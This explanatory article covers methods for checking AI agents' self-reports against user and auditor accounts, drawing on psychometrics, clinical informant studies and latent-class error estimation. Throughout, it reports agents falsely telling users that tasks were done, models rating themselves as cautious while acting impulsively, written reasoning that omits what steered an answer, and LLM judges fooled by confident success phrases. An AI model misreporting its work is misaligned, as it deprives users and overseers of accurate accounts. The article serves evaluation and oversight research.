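# Checking an AI agent's self-report against human participants and independent auditors

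## What the three sources are and what agreement between them means

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as editing files, sending messages or filling in forms on websites. People who study how agents behave can draw on three accounts of what an agent did, from the agent itself, the person who used it, and an auditor who took no part in the work. For example, suppose a user asks a scheduling agent to arrange a call with a supplier on Thursday at ten. The agent replies that it has booked the meeting, and the satisfied user rates the session five out of five. The next day, an auditor opens the calendar and finds no entry.

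The case is invented, but agents often make this kind of false report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents handled customer-service requests and a program checked the database at the end. Among the runs that failed, the agent had told the customer that the job was done in 45% of airline cases, 47% of retail cases and 3% of telecom cases. The telecom figure may be low because the customer's side could check the outcome, but one such setting isn't enough to establish the cause. Software played all the customers, so the data cannot show how many real customers would have left satisfied.

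### The three accounts and the record

A self-report is any statement by the agent about its own actions, traits, reasons or states, such as "I have booked the meeting" or the score it gives itself on a personality questionnaire. A participant report is what a person who used or dealt with the agent says about its behaviour. An auditor judgement is an assessment of that behaviour by a person or system that took no part in the interaction. Many auditors are now language models, and researchers call a model that rates or classifies another model's output an LLM judge.

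The record is the evidence that the interaction left behind, such as logs, the final state of files, and tool calls (the commands the agent issued to other software). It is a basis for judgement and should not count as a fourth opinion. Somebody has to compare it with a claim, and the comparison can go wrong. If a calendar is empty, for example, the agent may have written to a second calendar, or a colleague may have deleted the entry overnight. Even Advani's figures, which start from a database, required interpreting the agents' closing messages. Pattern-matching rules sorted these messages into claims of success and admissions of failure, and human readers agreed with the rules 91.5% of the time in a check of 200 runs.

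An agent's report of work or completion is an overclaim if the agent's own record contradicts it. A claim that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts is unresolved, and an auditor who marks it false has made a mistake.

Users know what they wanted, whereas auditors have to guess. An agent can finish a task and still handle it in a way its user never authorised. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 Reddit posts to catalogue 23 such failures, including false claims to have completed an action. But users may struggle to notice the most serious failures. In a follow-up study of 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated as most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. These noticeability ratings are opinions, since the researchers had no logs to check what people had missed.

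### Four kinds of self-report

What a participant or an auditor can check depends on the subject of the agent's statement.

Reports of actions are the easiest to check, because an action usually leaves a trace. The user sees whatever part of it reaches them, such as an invitation in the inbox, while an auditor can read the tool calls. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without any attacker, lists typical false reports, such as an agent telling the user that an email went out after the email tool returned a failure, or reporting that all five files uploaded when only three did. Its annotation rules count a wrong action and a false report of it as separate errors, so an agent with read-only permission makes one error by calling an editing tool and another by telling the user that it changed the title. Sometimes the agent has already received evidence that its claim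 is false. In *RUIBench* (2026), a study of agents that operate robots, 82.1% of the failed episodes of Claude Code and 70.9% of those of Codex (two commercial coding agents) ended in a claim of completion. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera frames, which the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% and 80.9% of those false claims, respectively.

A single session can't settle whether an agent's report of a trait, such as "I am cautious", is accurate. A user sees a few sessions, all on their own tasks, while an auditor can put many agents through the same set of situations and compare them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) did this with 25 models. All of them rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point impulsiveness scale, yet most leaned towards the impulsive option in scenario tests. The size of that gap depends on how one lines up the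 scales, because a questionnaire score and a rate of impulsive choices are in different units. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict which of them would behave more impulsively than the others, a result that doesn't depend on lining up the scales.

An agent's reasons are harder to check. If the agent explains that it chose Thursday because the supplier prefers mornings, the user can judge only whether that sounds plausible. An auditor can also experiment by removing the supposed reason and seeing whether the choice changes. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments of this type by Turpin and colleagues, and later by Chen and colleagues, in which hints planted in a question steered the model's answer but were left out of its written reasoning. But nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*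 (2026) points out that researchers rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary by task and model.

A participant who reads a report of an inner state ("I am unsure about this", "I find this distressing") has only the words to judge it by. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two grounds for discounting such reports. Models learn from human text full of similar descriptions, and the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. An auditor with access to the model's internals has a little more evidence. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the experimenters altered a model's hidden activations, left the visible text alone, and tested whether the model's report tracked the change. They count a report as introspective only if it is accurate, the state caused it, the cause ran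 inside the model rather than through its reading of its own earlier output, and the report came from a representation of the state itself. This tests for privileged access, meaning information an agent has about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. The test works for states that an experimenter can plant, which do not yet include distress.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a rule for human reports of this kind that also applies to the other three. In his method, heterophenomenology, a report is data about what the subject believes about itself, and we need other methods to determine whether that belief is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies heterophenomenology to language models.

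### Measuring consistency, accuracy and agreement

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. If a scheduling agent is asked ten times whether it booked a meeting and says yes each time, its answers are highly reliable, but they are not valid if the calendar is empty.

The usual statistic for graded ratings is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores whether one set is higher overall. If a user rates three sessions 5, 6 and 7 and an auditor rates them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 even though they never give a session the same score.

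Yes-or-no claims need different measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a source calls true, and specificity is the share of false cases that it calls false. *CodeActionBench* (2026) reports results for three agent set-ups that controlled a robot by writing code. Each set-up made 75 attempts, and a separate program checked whether they succeeded. The agents claimed success in 54 of 55, 36 of 37 and 30 of 34 successful attempts, so their sensitivity was 98.2%, 97.3% and 88.2%. They also claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts, so their specificity was at most 85.0%, 65.8% and 73.2%. It may have been lower, because an attempt that hit its time or tool-call limit could end with no claim.

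Sensitivity and specificity can each mislead on their own. Advani found two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened. Such a source has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so its reports carry no information about whether the agent succeeded.

Both measures require someone to know the truth. When there are only two opinions to compare, the natural figure is the share of cases in which they match, and this can flatter them badly. Suppose a user and an auditor each say whether the agent made the booking in 100 sessions:

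| | Auditor: booked | Auditor: not booked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: booked | 85 | 9 | 94 |
| User: not booked | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree in 86 sessions of 100, which sounds respectable. But two people who say "booked" 94% and 90% of the time will agree often even if they answer at random. The agreement to expect by chance is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.852. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, expresses how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

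κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.05

This pair's kappa is close to 0, which means they agreed about as often as they would by chance; a kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. As the table shows, this is because the user noticed only one of the ten sessions that the auditor marked as failures. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes the same problem in medicine. Pairs of reviewers who judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate agreed in 60% to 82.5% of cases. If each reviewer had called 80% of the operations appropriate, each pair would have agreed in 68% of cases by chance alone.

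Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* credits this observation to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. If half the bookings had failed, with 43 joint "booked" verdicts, 43 joint "not booked" and the other 14 split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. A low kappa may therefore reflect rare failures as well as careless observers, and readers can tell which if a study prints the whole table.

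### Triangulation

Psychologists faced the problem of combining fallible accounts long before AI agents existed. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) starts from the observation that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Among the schoolchildren in one early study, peer ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings had mostly captured the children's general opinion of each other.

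Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits by several methods and print every correlation in one matrix. Suppose the traits are an agent's honesty and friendliness, and the methods are user ratings and auditor ratings. Convergent validity requires users' and auditors' honesty ratings to correlate. Discriminant validity requires that correlation to exceed the one between users' honesty ratings and auditors' friendliness ratings. Ideally, it should also exceed the correlation between users' own honesty and friendliness ratings. If it doesn't, users may simply be rating agents they like as honest. With three or more traits, one can also check that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method. Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement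 between very different ones.

Their best data came from what was in effect an early three-source study. In it, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and were also rated by the assessment staff and by three teammates who had lived with them for six days. For assertiveness, the ratings correlated at .71 between staff and teammates, .48 between staff and self, and .46 between teammates and self. For "unshakable poise", the correlations were .20, .22 and .14 in the same order. The staff had seen the other two sets of ratings before giving their own. Campbell and Fiske thought this had little influence, but they still gave most weight to the comparison of teammates with self, the only clearly independent pair.

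*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied three of these criteria to language models that played assigned characters. Methods converged in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% met all three criteria. In almost a third of the tests, then, two methods agreed about a trait without establishing that they had measured that trait rather than a related one.

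Campbell and Fiske called their approach "methodological triangulation", after the way surveyors locate a point from several positions. The sociologist Norman Denzin broadened the idea, and Harvey (2012), in *Researching the Real World*, notes that writers on method often trace the standard list of types to Denzin's 1970 work. Denzin (2015), in *Triangulation*, lists four types: combining data from different times, places or persons; using several investigators; applying several theories; and using several methods. Comparing the accounts of agent, user and auditor is mainly the first type, but it is also the fourth when the auditor works from logs and the user from memory.

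Denzin no longer sees triangulation as a way to establish the truth. He argues that nobody can capture objective reality and that we should expect different methods to give different pictures. His objection matters little when checking whether a calendar entry exists, but it matters more when judging an agent's traits. A user who calls an agent pushy and an auditor who calls it efficient may both be describing the same conduct accurately.

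### When sources share an error

Suppose the auditor in the opening case had read the chat but not opened the calendar. The auditor would have seen a confident report of a booking and a pleased user, and marked the session a success. The agent, the user and the auditor would have agreed but been wrong, because all three accounts would have rested on the agent's statement that it had made the booking.

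Sources can agree because they are right or because they share an error, and agreement alone does not show which. Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources' errors are independent, meaning that, whatever the truth is, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely. Their errors are not independent if, for example, the user learns of a booking from the agent.

Auditors can fail it too. In Advani's tests, LLM judges scored a run's completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the run contained phrases like "successfully updated", whatever the actual outcome. A judge may also share the agent's false belief before it reads anything. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself, and so overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company.

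Adding more judges of the same type does not solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences and found that together they carried about as much information as two independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the 51 items may be contested, but accounting for disagreement among the annotators explained little of the gap between nine votes and two. More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors correlated at .56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as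 often as independent judges would. The errors of leading models correlated at only .07 with those of small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

These figures compare judges with other judges on short texts, so nobody should apply them to an agent, its user and an auditor. They do show that judges can be accurate and come from different makers without being independent. The evidence the auditor examined matters more. In the opening case, the auditor's verdict was useful because it was based on the calendar, which the agent's message could not alter.

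## What studies of people show when self, partner and observer disagree

A calendar entry can show whether an agent booked a meeting, but no such simple record exists for how anxious a child is or how well a patient and a therapist work together. Researchers who study such questions have long collected accounts from the person concerned, from people who deal with that person and from outside observers. These accounts usually agree only weakly, and much of the research concerns how to interpret the disagreement.

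### Children, parents and teachers

Child mental health has some of the most extensive data, because clinicians often give similar questionnaires to the child, a parent and a teacher. In 1987, Achenbach and colleagues pooled 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986, according to *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*. The average correlation was .27 between parents and teachers, .25 between parents and children, and .20 between teachers and children. At .27, parents' scores account for only about 7% of the variation in teachers' scores.

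De Los Reyes and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2015 with 341 studies from 1989 to 2014 and found an average agreement of .28. As *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* notes, agreement was higher for problems that others can easily see. It averaged .30 for externalizing problems, such as aggression, and .25 for internalizing problems, such as anxiety. It was also higher between informants from the same setting, such as a mother and a father, than between a parent and a teacher.

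*The validity, reliability and normative scores of the parent, teacher and self report versions of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire*, which also reproduces the 1987 averages, reports a similar pattern within one large Chinese sample. Ratings of children aged 3 to 17 by 1,965 pairs of parents and teachers correlated at .44 for hyperactivity but only .23 for emotional symptoms. Parents agreed better with the children themselves on emotional symptoms, at .42. Agreement is also weak among adults. ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology* gives an average correlation of .304 between adults' self-reports and other people's reports about them when the two used different questionnaires.

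Informants also differ in how many problems they report. *Cross-informant agreement between parent-reported and adolescent self-reported problems in 25 societies* compared 27,861 adolescents' ratings of their own problems with their parents' ratings. In almost all the societies, adolescents reported more problems on every scale than their parents did.

Occasionally a study finds very high agreement. *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, a study of children born with fused forearm bones, found that parents' and children's reports correlated at .80 for total symptoms and .84 for anxiety. The paper warns that this does not make either report accurate, because the same family circumstances, such as parents' own distress, could have shaped both. The sample was also small and its symptom scores varied widely, which can raise a correlation.

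### The Operations Triad Model

Psychologists have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) opens with two of them. Roberts and Caspi argued in 2001 that an average of two judges is like a questionnaire with two items, and that the way to fix poor agreement is to "use more judges". Hunsley and Mash argued in 2007 that parents, teachers and children have different perspectives, so each can contribute something the others cannot.

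Averaging the reports, or analysing only what they share, makes sense if disagreement is noise but discards information if disagreement is meaningful. De Los Reyes and colleagues complain that researchers often justify collecting several reports on the grounds that disagreement is informative, then analyse them as if it were noise. One common shortcut is an "and" rule, which counts a behaviour as present only if at least two informants report it. Others are an "or" rule, which requires only one report, and naming one informant's report as the primary outcome before a trial begins. None of these shortcuts tests whether the disagreement was error.

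Their alternative, the Operations Triad Model, separates three readings of a set of reports and attaches a test to each.

**Converging operations** means that the reports lead to the same conclusion. Researchers must decide beforehand how consistent the reports have to be to qualify. For treatment trials, the review gives the example of requiring at least 80% of the outcome measures to favour the treatment over the comparison. With ten measures from parents, teachers and clinicians, at least eight would have to favour the treatment.

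**Diverging operations** means that the reports differ because the behaviour itself differs, for instance between home and school. Researchers should also predict this in advance, and this explanation requires the most evidence. First, each informant's report must be reliable and valid on its own. The review suggests a minimum of .70 on coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items relate to one another, plus a significant correlation with a third person's report of a related problem. Second, the questionnaires must have matching items and response scales, because differences between them might otherwise cause the gap between reports. Third, the study must separately measure the variation thought to explain the gap and show that the gap changes with it.

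**Compensating operations** means that the disagreement is measurement error, perhaps because one informant is unreliable, one report is invalid, or the questionnaires differ. Once researchers have shown this, they may drop the bad report or combine the good ones statistically.

A 2009 study by De Los Reyes and colleagues found evidence that parents and teachers can disagree about a child's behaviour and each be right about the setting they know. Parents and teachers reported on children's disruptive behaviour, and independent observers watched each child in a laboratory, once with the parent and once with an unfamiliar examiner. Children who misbehaved with the parent tended to be those only the parent had described as disruptive, while children who misbehaved with the examiner tended to be those only the teacher had described as disruptive. Where both adults had reported problems, the children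 tended to misbehave in both situations.

Other findings in the review support this reading less firmly. In one experiment, researchers trained mothers and adolescents to think about specific settings, such as parties, when they reported how much the mother knew about the adolescent's activities. Their reports then differed more, which fits the idea that they were drawing on different settings but does not show that either side had become more accurate. In another experiment, clinicians were more likely to see signs of conduct disorder when a written case described the child as having troubled parents or peers. The review presents this as evidence that trained judges use context, but it might equally show that context biases them.

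De Los Reyes and colleagues claim that every pattern of findings fits exactly one of the three readings, but their own tests leave some patterns unclassified. If a parent and a teacher disagree, both questionnaires pass the usual checks, and nobody observed the child independently, there is no evidence that the child's behaviour varied or that either report was faulty. The disagreement is then best described as unresolved. They acknowledge that their support for meaningful divergence comes largely from studies of children's disruptive behaviour, where the adults clearly see the child in different settings and researchers have good laboratory tasks for observing the behaviour. They also acknowledge that few fields have agreed on how much consistency should count as convergence.

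Under the model, low agreement is weak evidence about the quality of any one source. *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence*, a recent meta-analysis, makes the same point about attention disorders. A teacher's rating scale can match an external criterion well and still agree only modestly with a parent's ratings.

### Who knows what about a personality

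*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) presents the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts whether people or those who know them will judge a given trait more accurately. People should judge themselves more accurately on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Others should be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, which are clearly good or bad to have, such as intelligence.

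The reasons for these predictions differ. Friends lack information about a person's worrying because they cannot see most of it. On evaluative traits, people's motives distort how they see themselves. In her essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), for the National Humanities Center, Vazire argues that people have too much at stake in judging their own personality to do it neutrally. She adds that the motives vary and can lower a person's self-view as well as raise it.

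Her results on evaluative traits support this. Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, she reports that self-ratings of these traits had almost no relationship to reality. Some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so their ratings barely distinguished people who had a trait from people who didn't. Friends and relatives often rated people more highly than people rated themselves, so vanity doesn't explain the result. They were generous to nearly everyone, but they still gave higher ratings to the more intelligent and attractive people.

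That kind of generosity does little harm to comparisons between people. If friends add about a point to everyone's score, the ranking stays about the same, and a researcher who knows the size of the bonus can subtract it. Errors that differ from person to person can't be corrected this way. The average gap between self-ratings and other people's ratings therefore doesn't show which are more accurate. To determine that, a study needs a criterion that neither group supplied.

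Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, applied this test to everyday behaviour. They first documented how strongly people believe that each person is the best expert on themselves, then compared how well self-ratings and other people's ratings predicted what a person did. Vazire later summed up this work by saying that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. That is an average across traits, and her model implies that self-ratings are more accurate for some traits and other people's ratings for others. The model gives no clear answer for a trait that is both hard to see and flattering to have, such as private honesty, because other people lack the information and the person has a reason to misjudge it.

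### Clients, therapists and observers

Psychotherapy is closer to the situation of an agent and its user, because client and therapist both describe the same sessions. The working alliance is their bond and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. Clients, therapists and outside observers can all rate it using versions of the same questionnaire.

Clients and therapists can rate their alliance differently even though they attend the same sessions. Igra, Lavidor and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-analysis of client-therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance*, pooled 22 comparisons involving clients with schizophrenia-spectrum, personality or substance-use disorders. The two sets of ratings differed by 0.46 standard deviations on average. How closely they correlate varies widely between trials. In *Acceptance, Safety, and Effect Sizes in Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy*,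 a pilot study, the correlation was .52, and clients' average ratings were higher at all three points in treatment. In *Working Alliance in Blended Versus Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioral Treatment*, patients' and therapists' overall scores were not significantly related. Of the three components, only their ratings of agreement on tasks were significantly related.

Comparing ratings with treatment outcomes can show whose rating is more useful. *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression* reviewed 27 studies of people aged 14 to 24, and 24 of them linked a better alliance with better results. Clients supplied the ratings in 15 of the studies and therapists in only two, so the review provides little evidence about therapists' judgement.

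In trials that compare client and therapist ratings of the alliance, clients' ratings track outcomes slightly more closely. *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial comparing online with face-to-face* therapy for depression measured the alliance at the end of treatment. Among clients treated in person, clients' overall ratings correlated at −.42 with their final depression scores, after adjustment for initial depression. The therapists' ratings correlated at −.24, which was not significant. The correlations are negative because a better alliance went with less depression. Neither set of ratings significantly predicted a different measure of improvement, which also took initial depression into account.

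*Does the Quality of the Working Alliance Predict Treatment Outcome* reports a similar comparison for 40 traumatised patients treated online. Patients' overall ratings of the alliance correlated at .33 with improvement in anxiety, against .25 for therapists' ratings. With so few patients, that gap could easily be chance. The .33 was also the only significant result in a table of 40 correlations, and about two would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold if the alliance were unrelated to outcome.

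Even if clients' alliance ratings clearly predicted outcomes better than other raters' did, the result would need careful interpretation, because clients usually report the outcome too. In both trials, the symptom scores came from questionnaires that clients filled in about themselves. A client who tends to answer cheerfully will report a good alliance and few symptoms, so the two scores will correlate whatever happened in therapy. This is the shared-method problem that Campbell and Fiske described. A study of AI agents would have the same problem if it used users' satisfaction to confirm their ratings of the agent's competence.

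In *Internet-Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy With Interoceptive Exposure for Panic Disorder*, neither the patient's nor the therapist's rating of their relationship in any single week predicted the outcome, but patients improved more when their therapist's rating rose during treatment. The paper suggests that therapists notice how engaged a patient is. Therapists may also rate the relationship higher because they see the patient recovering, in which case the rating follows the outcome.

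Outside observers have no stake in the relationship, but they have to infer a bond from what they see and hear. *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction* tested an observer's version of the standard alliance questionnaire and concluded that its raters needed revised training and further calibration. Clients' and therapists' own ratings were highly repeatable by comparison, but the paper says this is probably because the same person gave the rating each time. Such repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy, especially since an alliance can change from week to week.

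### Doctors, charts and actors

Therapy researchers have no direct measurement of an alliance to check the ratings against. Medical researchers came closer to measuring doctors' care directly. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, Peabody and colleagues (2000) sent trained actors, known as standardized patients, unannounced into two clinics for American veterans. Each actor presented a scripted case and then completed a structured report on what the doctor had done. The researchers also scored the doctor's chart of the same visit. Finally, the doctors worked through written cases, or vignettes, that matched the actors' cases exactly.

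Twenty doctors, drawn at random from 98 who had agreed to take part, each handled eight cases, giving 160 scores for each method. Each score was the percentage of steps on the same required list that the doctor had carried out. A larger follow-up, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, covered 116 randomly selected doctors at four sites, two of them private. UCSF (2004) reported the scores.

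| Source of the score | Peabody and colleagues | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized patients' reports | 76.2% | 73% |
| Vignettes | 71.0% | 68% |
| Medical charts | 65.6% | 63% |

Charts gave the lowest score both times, about ten points below the actors' reports. Doctors do not write down everything they do, so a reviewer who relies on the chart will mark some completed steps as missing. A chart can also list an examination that never took place. The ten-point gap is the net result of both kinds of error, so false entries would shrink it by offsetting omissions.

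The vignettes came closer than the documentation did, even though they recorded only what doctors said they would do. But this comparison used group averages, which can be nearly the same on two measures even when the doctors who do well on one do badly on the other. The averages therefore don't show that self-report is more accurate than documentation for an individual doctor. The 2000 study recommends vignettes for measuring the care provided by a group of physicians, which its averages support. Doctors answering a vignette were also told which case to consider and invited to answer fully, which doesn't happen in a busy clinic.

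The actors took part in the visit, but they were better witnesses than ordinary patients because they knew what the correct care was, had a checklist, and had no illness to worry about. Peabody's team still checked their accuracy. In *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (2002), actors covertly recorded their visits so that the researchers could compare the actors' reports with the tapes.

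### What carries over to AI agents

An agent's closing summary of its work is like the medical chart, because the party being examined writes both. A log of tool calls is more like the tape, provided the surrounding software creates the log and the agent can't edit it.

The correlations of .2 to .3 are not a suitable benchmark for agents, because they come mostly from questionnaires about children whom parents and teachers see in different places. An agent and its user describe the same session, so a difference in setting cannot explain why one says a booking exists and the other says it doesn't. A difference in setting might, however, explain a disagreement about traits. A user who gives an agent routine errands and an auditor who puts it under pressure could reach opposite views of its caution and both be right. This is easier to check with agents than with children, because an auditor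 can run the same agent many times in both kinds of situation.

Vazire's predictions depend on facts about people, so applying them to AI agents requires more caution. She expects self-reports to do well on hidden traits because people have information about their own moods that others lack. We don't know whether agents have any such privileged access, though researchers have begun to test the observability prediction on language models.

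In her account, personal motives push some people's self-ratings on evaluative traits up and others' down. An agent's self-description may instead come from its training, which can include how to describe itself. An agent that has learned to call itself careful and honest could keep doing so however it behaves. Every copy of the agent would then be biased in the same direction, and agents from different companies with similar ideas of a good assistant might be too. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, which is consistent with this explanation, but the ratings alone can't show that training was the cause.

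This kind of error is harder to detect than the scattered errors Vazire found in people. Asking the agent again would produce the same answer, and asking a second agent might too. An LLM judge with similar training might also find the description convincing. Parents, teachers and therapists have their own biases, but they and the person they rate were not trained to give the same account.

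## What three reports can establish when nobody knows the truth

To learn whether people or their friends judged a trait more accurately, Vazire needed a criterion that neither had supplied. Studies of agents often lack one, because nobody kept a log or because no log would settle the question. Researchers can still infer how accurate each of three sources is from the pattern of agreement among them, but only if their errors are independent.

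### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate when nobody knows the patient's true condition. Its data came from five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery, as Walter and Irwig (1988) describe in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. The method treats the truth as a hidden category, or latent class, and assumes that nothing else makes the observers agree more often than chance. It then looks for the error rates that make the observed ratings most likely.

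The analyst starts with a guess about each case, often the majority verdict, and grades every source against those guesses. The analyst then uses the grades to recalculate the probability that each case is true, giving more weight to the sources that did well, and grades the sources again, repeating these steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene called this procedure, the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, "slow but sure". But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, warn that it can settle on an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall, and that a majority vote can be a bad place to start.

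Three sources are the minimum because with fewer, there are more unknowns than independent figures to estimate them from. If three sources each answer yes or no, a case can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 1, so seven of them are free to vary. The unknowns also number seven. They are the prevalence (the share of cases that are really true), three sensitivities and three specificities. Two sources would give only three free shares for five unknowns.

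With three sources, there are as many unknowns as free shares in the data, so nothing is left to test whether the errors were independent. With a fourth source, there are 15 free shares and nine unknowns, which leaves six for that test.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, needed only two sources because they used two populations. Their data were the results of two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. Each population supplied three free shares, which matched the six unknowns in total because Hui and Walter assumed that each test had the same error rates in both places and that only the prevalence differed. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had proved, the same tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

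A study of agents could do the same with an agent and an auditor, using easy and hard tasks as the two populations. The weak point is the assumption that error rates are the same in both populations. Advani's agents, for example, falsely claimed success far more often in failed retail runs than in failed telecom runs.

### A thousand sessions

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, the agent finished the job in 600. After each session, the agent, the participant and an auditor separately report whether the job was done. The agent has a sensitivity of .98 and a specificity of .30, the participant .90 and .60, and the auditor .90 and .95. The agent therefore reports success in 98% of the sessions where it finished the job, but also in 70% of those where it didn't.

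If the errors are independent, multiplying these rates gives the expected number of sessions with each pattern. For example, all three sources report "done" in 600 × .98 × .90 × .90 = 476.3 of the successful sessions and 400 × .70 × .40 × .05 = 5.6 of the failed ones.

| Agent | Participant | Auditor | Truly done | Truly not done | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| done | done | done | 476.3 | 5.6 | 481.9 |
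| done | done | not done | 52.9 | 106.4 | 159.3 |
| done | not done | done | 52.9 | 8.4 | 61.3 |
| done | not done | not done | 5.9 | 159.6 | 165.5 |
| not done | done | done | 9.7 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| not done | done | not done | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.7 |
| not done | not done | done | 1.1 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| not done | not done | not done | 0.1 | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Total | | | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A majority vote counts about 715 sessions as done, which is 115 too many. It gets 131 sessions wrong, whereas the auditor alone would get 80 wrong. Most of the majority vote's errors come from the second row, where the agent and the participant outvote the auditor, but only a third of the 159 sessions were really done.

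The odds favor the auditor in that dispute. Before anyone reports, the odds that a session was done are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The agent says "done" in 98% of successes and 70% of failures, so its claim multiplies the odds by only .98/.70 = 1.4. The participant's "done" multiplies them by .90/.40 = 2.25, and the auditor's "not done" multiplies them by .10/.95, or about 0.105. The final odds are about 0.5, which means the probability that the session was done is one in three.

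Applying the same arithmetic to every row shows that the best possible rule for these data is to follow the auditor unless the agent and the participant both say "not done". This rule makes about 77 errors, only two or three fewer per thousand sessions than following the auditor alone. A vote that counts all three equally does much worse than the auditor alone.

Majority voting fails here because the agent is wrong more often than right about failures. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the same point about repeated verdicts from one LLM judge, where the majority is reliable only if the judge is right more than half the time on both true and false cases. A latent class model requires only that the judge accept true cases more often than false ones, by any margin. The smallest LLM in the study met this condition even though it accepted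 78.6% of wrong answers on one benchmark.

A majority vote is also a misleading answer key. If it were used to grade the reports in the example, the auditor's sensitivity would appear to be .78 instead of .90, and the participant's specificity would appear to be .84 instead of .60. The auditor and the participant would then look about equally accurate.

### Solving for each source

A researcher sees only the last column of the table and must recover the accuracies from it. For yes/no answers, the covariance of two sources is the share of sessions in which both say "done", minus the product of the shares in which each says it. The covariance is zero if the two sources' answers are unrelated. In the table, the agent says "done" in 86.8% of sessions, the participant in 70.0%, and both in 64.12%, so their covariance is .6412 − .868 × .700 = .0336.

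Write p for the prevalence, S for a source's sensitivity, and F for the rate at which it says "done" in failed sessions (1 minus its specificity). If the agent, A, and the participant, P, make independent errors, both say "done" in a share S(A)S(P) of the successes and F(A)F(P) of the failures. So

cov(A,P) = pS(A)S(P) + (1 − p)F(A)F(P) − [pS(A) + (1 − p)F(A)] × [pS(P) + (1 − p)F(P)]

Multiplying this out and collecting terms leaves

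cov(A,P) = p(1 − p) × [S(A) − F(A)] × [S(P) − F(P)] = p(1 − p)J(A)J(P)

where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J measures how well a source tells successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for one whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. The agent's J is .28, the participant's .50 and the auditor's .85.

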